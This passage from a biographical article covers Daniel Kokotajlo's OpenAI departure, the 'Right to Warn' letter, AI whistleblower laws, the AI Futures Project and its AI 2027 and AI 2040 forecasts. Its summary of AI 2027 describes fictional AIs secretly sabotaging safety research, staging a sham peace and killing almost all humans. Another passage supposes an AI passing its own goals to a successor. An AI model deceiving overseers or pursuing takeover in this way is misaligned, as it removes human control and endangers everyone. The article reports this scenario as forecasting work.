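Under the new rules, he could also sell his shares from June. The old $2 million limit for former employees would not have affected him much, since he valued his stake at $1.7 million, but he needed to be allowed into the tender offer. When OpenAI held one in late 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that the looser rules might let the heads of Anthropic, a direct competitor, sell any OpenAI shares they owned. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

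There is no public record of whether Kokotajlo sold in either round. If he kept his whole stake and it grew in line with OpenAI's valuation, from $86 billion to $500 billion, it would have been worth almost $10 million by the second sale. That is an upper estimate, because new investment dilutes existing holders. It gives some idea of what a former employee would have lost in a lasting dispute with OpenAI, which was much more than anyone involved could have known in April 2024.

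Kokotajlo told Patel he understood that Aschenbrenner did lose the equity he turned down. That equity had never vested, so the promise about vested units didn't cover it.

### The letter of 4 June

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's message to former staff, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, signed under their own names. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, the only named signatory still working at a leading AI company. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the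 letter.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
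3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. A researcher who thinks a company is about to build a system it cannot control may have no crime to report, however good the evidence. Kokotajlo's complaint about OpenAI was of this kind.

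Under the first principle, companies would give up what OpenAI had just abandoned, so by June it was the easiest for OpenAI to accept. The fourth is much more demanding. The signatories agree that employees should first use an adequate internal process if there is one, but hold that until there is, they should be free to go public with their concerns. They do not define "adequate", which in practice leaves employees to judge whether a process qualifies. A company could reasonably object that one mistaken researcher might then publish information that helps a competitor or a hostile government. Saunders partly answers this objection in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by separating trade secrets, which could help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no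 competitive advantage. The distinction works well for a memo about a skipped safety review, but less well for a test result showing that a new model has a dangerous ability, because competitors would also learn from it what is possible.

### The charge of recklessness

The letter appeared alongside the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, about a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees. The group accused the company of putting profits and growth first and using aggressive tactics to keep workers quiet. Kokotajlo told the paper that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to reach AGI.

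The newsletter Platformer responded with a fair question as its headline, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Documents already supported the complaint about exit agreements. Most of the rest was a judgment about the company's culture and priorities, and the main specific incident was the test of Bing in India. The lack of detail is hard to interpret, though, because people who knew of something worse were still bound by confidentiality obligations and could not have published it. The article would probably have looked much the same either way.

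Microsoft later withdrew its denial of the Bing claim, acknowledging that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. This supports the central part of what Kokotajlo had heard second-hand, though it does not show that the tests harmed anyone. OpenAI's general response to the group was that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the technology was crucial.

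When Kokotajlo estimated in August that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, Fortune named eight of them, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Those names allow readers to check part of the claim. But Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier, was also estimating the group's original size, which depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. In a TIME profile published on 5 September, he said that "a sane civilization would not be proceeding" with the technology until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe.

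### Laws and resignations since then

Looking back on his resignation, Kokotajlo told Patel that he had been more afraid than he needed to be, above all of accidentally breaking the law. He therefore proposed making it legal to tell the government about a dangerous secret project. He thought protection from retaliation would also be useful, but that legality alone would be enough to make some people come forward.

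California has since passed a law along these lines. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids leading AI developers from stopping or punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not need to show that the company has broken a law. The signatories had complained that existing protections did not cover such cases. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which is close to part of the letter's second principle.

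The act is still much narrower than the letter. It protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that might not have included a forecaster like Kokotajlo. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not interviews with a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would apply nationally and also cover failures to respond to serious dangers, even when no existing law is broken.

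The most prominent resignation since Kokotajlo's came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", a phrase Nolan (2026) put in the headline of her Fortune report. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, writes that he was criticizing both Anthropic and its competitors. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

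Coxon's complaint, like Kokotajlo's, was mostly a forecast. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. The equity Coxon gave up had not vested, whereas Kokotajlo's had. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and he still owned equity in it when he published a warning about the whole industry, which drew more than 115 million views. Under OpenAI's exit papers of early 2024, a former employee who had signed and then spoken out like that could have put their equity at risk.

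## The launch of the AI Futures Project and its first work

Within months of leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo had resumed the story he stopped writing in 2021 and was setting up a nonprofit to finish it.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo founded the group to write the promised sequel. Its members have said little about why they needed their own organisation to do this, but OpenAI had limited what he could publish, and any AI company would have found it awkward to release a story in which a leading AI company loses control of its models. Eli Lifland, who wrote the first draft, gave another reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thought nobody had written a plausible scenario that followed AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and he found this "kind of crazy".

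### Formation and legal status

The group's first annual tax return, which the data site Siviq republishes, lists its year of formation as 2024, its location as Berkeley and its legal name as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. The group has since changed its legal name to AI Futures Project Inc.

The return shows the AI Futures Project receiving and spending money in 2024, so Kokotajlo can't have founded it in 2025, as some accounts say. They probably use the later date because few people had heard of the group before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Other accounts say October 2024, which is plausible, but the return gives only the year.

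The scenario is older than the organisation. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first version in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". If that date is right, Kokotajlo probably still worked at OpenAI when the draft began. Alexander says the project started in the summer of 2024. Lifland was speaking two years later and may have been counting informal work that Alexander left out.

The same history makes it harder to say who founded the organisation. Alexander names only Kokotajlo as founder, while the return lists five officers: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Jonas Vollmer. The best reading is that Kokotajlo founded the organisation, and that he and Lifland together started its forecasting work.

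The group is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a status under the American tax code for charitable, scientific and educational bodies. It pays no federal income tax on donations, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, it may not distribute profits to insiders or support political candidates, and it may do only limited lobbying.

The nonprofit claims this status for 2024 in its return but does not give the date of the tax authority's ruling. The ruling probably came between its 2024 and 2025 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund directed the 2024 grant through Epistea, a Czech nonprofit, which is a common arrangement for projects that cannot yet receive charitable grants themselves. It made the 2025 grant directly to the AI Futures Project. Recognition is normally backdated to the date of formation, though, if a group applies within 27 months.

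### The team

Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative when *AI 2027* appeared, and now ranks second. He had also worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and co-founded Sage, which builds interactive explanations of AI. Larsen had done AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group where he dealt with policymakers. Dean, a Harvard computer science student, specialised in chips and security and wrote the forecasts on both.

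Vollmer ran operations and communications. According to an earlier staff page of the AI Futures Project, he had co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo worked when he wrote the 2021 essay. He also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that had invested early in Anthropic. He therefore had a professional connection to a company whose progress the group forecasts, although Alexander openly cited the investment as evidence of good judgment. Vollmer no longer appears on the staff page, which now lists Lauren Mangla as managing director, Nicole Sanna as chief of staff and Brendan Halstead as a researcher who, like Lifland, specialises in forecasting AI capabilities.

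Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024. He wrote that he could not take credit for the forecast or even most of the writing. But Lifland says Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging, and was probably a very large part of the scenario's success.

The tax return is a poor guide to how much each person worked. It lists Kokotajlo and Vollmer at ten hours a week and the other three at five, but Lifland describes himself, Kokotajlo and Larsen as full-time. It lists no pay for any named officer, yet gives total officer pay as $154,439. It also describes a written whistleblower policy, although the checkbox for having one is marked "no". These look like the mistakes of a new organisation filling in a long form, and they give little reason to doubt the totals.

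### Funding

The group took in $760,281 in 2024, nearly all of it donations, and spent $226,188, mostly on staff. The public version of its tax return omits the donors' names, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of its grants. The fund recommended $505,000 for the group in 2024, $1,535,000 in 2025 and $1,305,000 in 2026. The money for these grants comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 he also promised to match up to $500,000 from other donors.

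In September 2025 the AI Futures Project reported a grant of $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,535,000, of which $95,000 was an earlier award. One of the twelve evaluators in that round was Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had reprinted Kokotajlo's public statement about leaving OpenAI.

At the same time, the group announced another $3.05 million from private donors, more than twice the fund's new grant. It does not name the "major individual donor" mentioned on its staff page or say how much that person gave. Outsiders can therefore check the fund's contribution but not who gave what may be the largest single gift.

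### Four proposals on transparency

The group published policy work before it published its forecast. In October 2024 Time ran *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, by Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy writer. They were an unusual pair because Ball had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Kokotajlo supported.

They first proposed that leading AI companies tell the public when they find that a model has reached a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. They also wanted each company to publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that outsiders could compare them with how the models behave. Their third proposal was that each company publish its safety case, the argument for why its systems will be safe, so that independent scientists could look for errors. Finally, they asked for legal protection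 for whistleblowers.

Only the last proposal repeats the right-to-warn letter. The other three would make the public less dependent on employees willing to risk their careers, since a company would have to disclose the facts itself. But the company would still judge whether a capability was major and how much of its safety case it could reveal. *AI 2027* illustrates the problem these three proposals were meant to solve, because in the story the public learns of the warning signs only after someone resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times.

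### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a method much like that of the 2021 essay. The group wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on trend extrapolation, expert feedback, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI and tabletop exercises. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend about four hours playing roles such as the US president or the head of the leading AI company, trying to act as the real person would. The group had run about 30 of these by the spring of 2025.

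The published scenario comes with detailed research supplements, but Lifland told AXRP that the team based the story only partly on forecasts it had already made. Dean's forecasts of computing power came early, and the team used them directly in the text. For the AIs' goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely, to which Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Most of the work on timelines, and on how quickly AI would go from automating research to superintelligence, came later. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team used these later forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning and made only small changes to the plot.

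Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the writing began but had moved to 2028 by publication, and the other authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 in the title partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, which can fall well before the median when the remaining probability is spread over many later years. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", but readers are more likely to remember the title than a percentile. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining the difference between the most likely year and the median.

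The team finished the darker ending first and thought it was more likely. It added a hopeful branch to show what success might look like and to avoid the overconfidence that a single ending could have suggested. Lifland said they tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem within a few months, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. An early preview had disappointed Austin Chen, who later approved the group's funding proposal on the website Manifund. He thought it suffered from "too many cooks in the kitchen", but found the version published on 3 April 2025 polished.

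### The story and its reception

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. They come close to automating all of its coding in early 2027, China steals the leading model, and within about a year the AIs have improved themselves to superintelligence. Staff then find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, and the AIs build a robot economy, arrange a sham peace between America and China, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer design, which happens to work. Humanity survives, although Astral Codex Ten calls the likely result of such a success "technofeudalism", with power in the hands of a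 small group of technology executives and officials.

The AI Futures Project counted about a million visitors to the website, and JD Vance, the US vice president, reportedly read the scenario. On a fundraising page, the group also lists praise it selected from Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Ball, whose views differ from the group's. A comment there by Neel Nanda, who had signed the right-to-warn letter, is more informative because he expected much slower progress than the scenario forecast. He still found the story "scarily plausible" and said it had made him think harder about whether an AI would try to pass on its own goals to its successor.

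*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a serious objection to the step from automated research to superintelligence in the group's later forecasts. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on the same step. People with long timelines argue that an AI could be excellent at AI research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields, and that collecting this data may take years however good the research is. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research does not address this objection.

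Alexander reported in 2025 that when people raise bottlenecks, Kokotajlo usually replies that his model already includes them and that progress would be even faster without them. This reply is incomplete for data. In August 2026, Lifland acknowledged that the group's newer model simply assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. He guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines "a bit", which may be right, but the size of that effect is the point in dispute.

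### Later forecasts and *AI 2040*

The authors' timelines first became longer. At the end of December 2025, the group published the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress. Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder" milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, was then late 2029. *AI 2027* had placed a similar milestone in early 2027. Newspapers reported the change, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in the coverage. To reduce confusion, it also switched the model's website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions by default instead of Lifland's. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines, and his median moved to mid-2028.

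The group's second large scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 9 July 2026. It recommends a "Plan A" that Kokotajlo and his colleagues consider plausible enough to aim for, whereas *AI 2027* was explicitly not a recommendation. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. The AI Futures Project's donation page outlines how they do this. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two countries enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could presumably destroy the other's AI computing power. Publishing all research goes much further than the disclosures Kokotajlo and Ball had asked for in 2024.

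In August the AI Futures Project updated its grading of its own story, *AI 2027*, and estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. This update left out some of the older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. The clear misses it reported included China's AI projects, which had not merged into one national effort as they do in the story's mid-2026 chapter, and public opinion, which had not come to treat AI as a leading issue nearly as fast as the project expected. *AI 2027* forecast that the best Chinese models would trail by about six months, close to the project's estimate of seven.

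The same update introduced a simpler way to forecast the automated coder. The method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At the 3.5 months the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be in the autumn of 2027.

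Less than three months later, they changed their minds sharply. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, AI's contribution to software research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

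All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

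The new forecast rests heavily on one report, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even in the fastest version of the group's model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues mostly looked for faults in the model. They also checked the conclusion with several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Some of these use Anthropic's reports about its work, so they are not fully independent of one another.

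Later that month Kokotajlo discussed the forecast with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough that the world needs a plan, and that governments should stop antagonising China if they may need a treaty with it.
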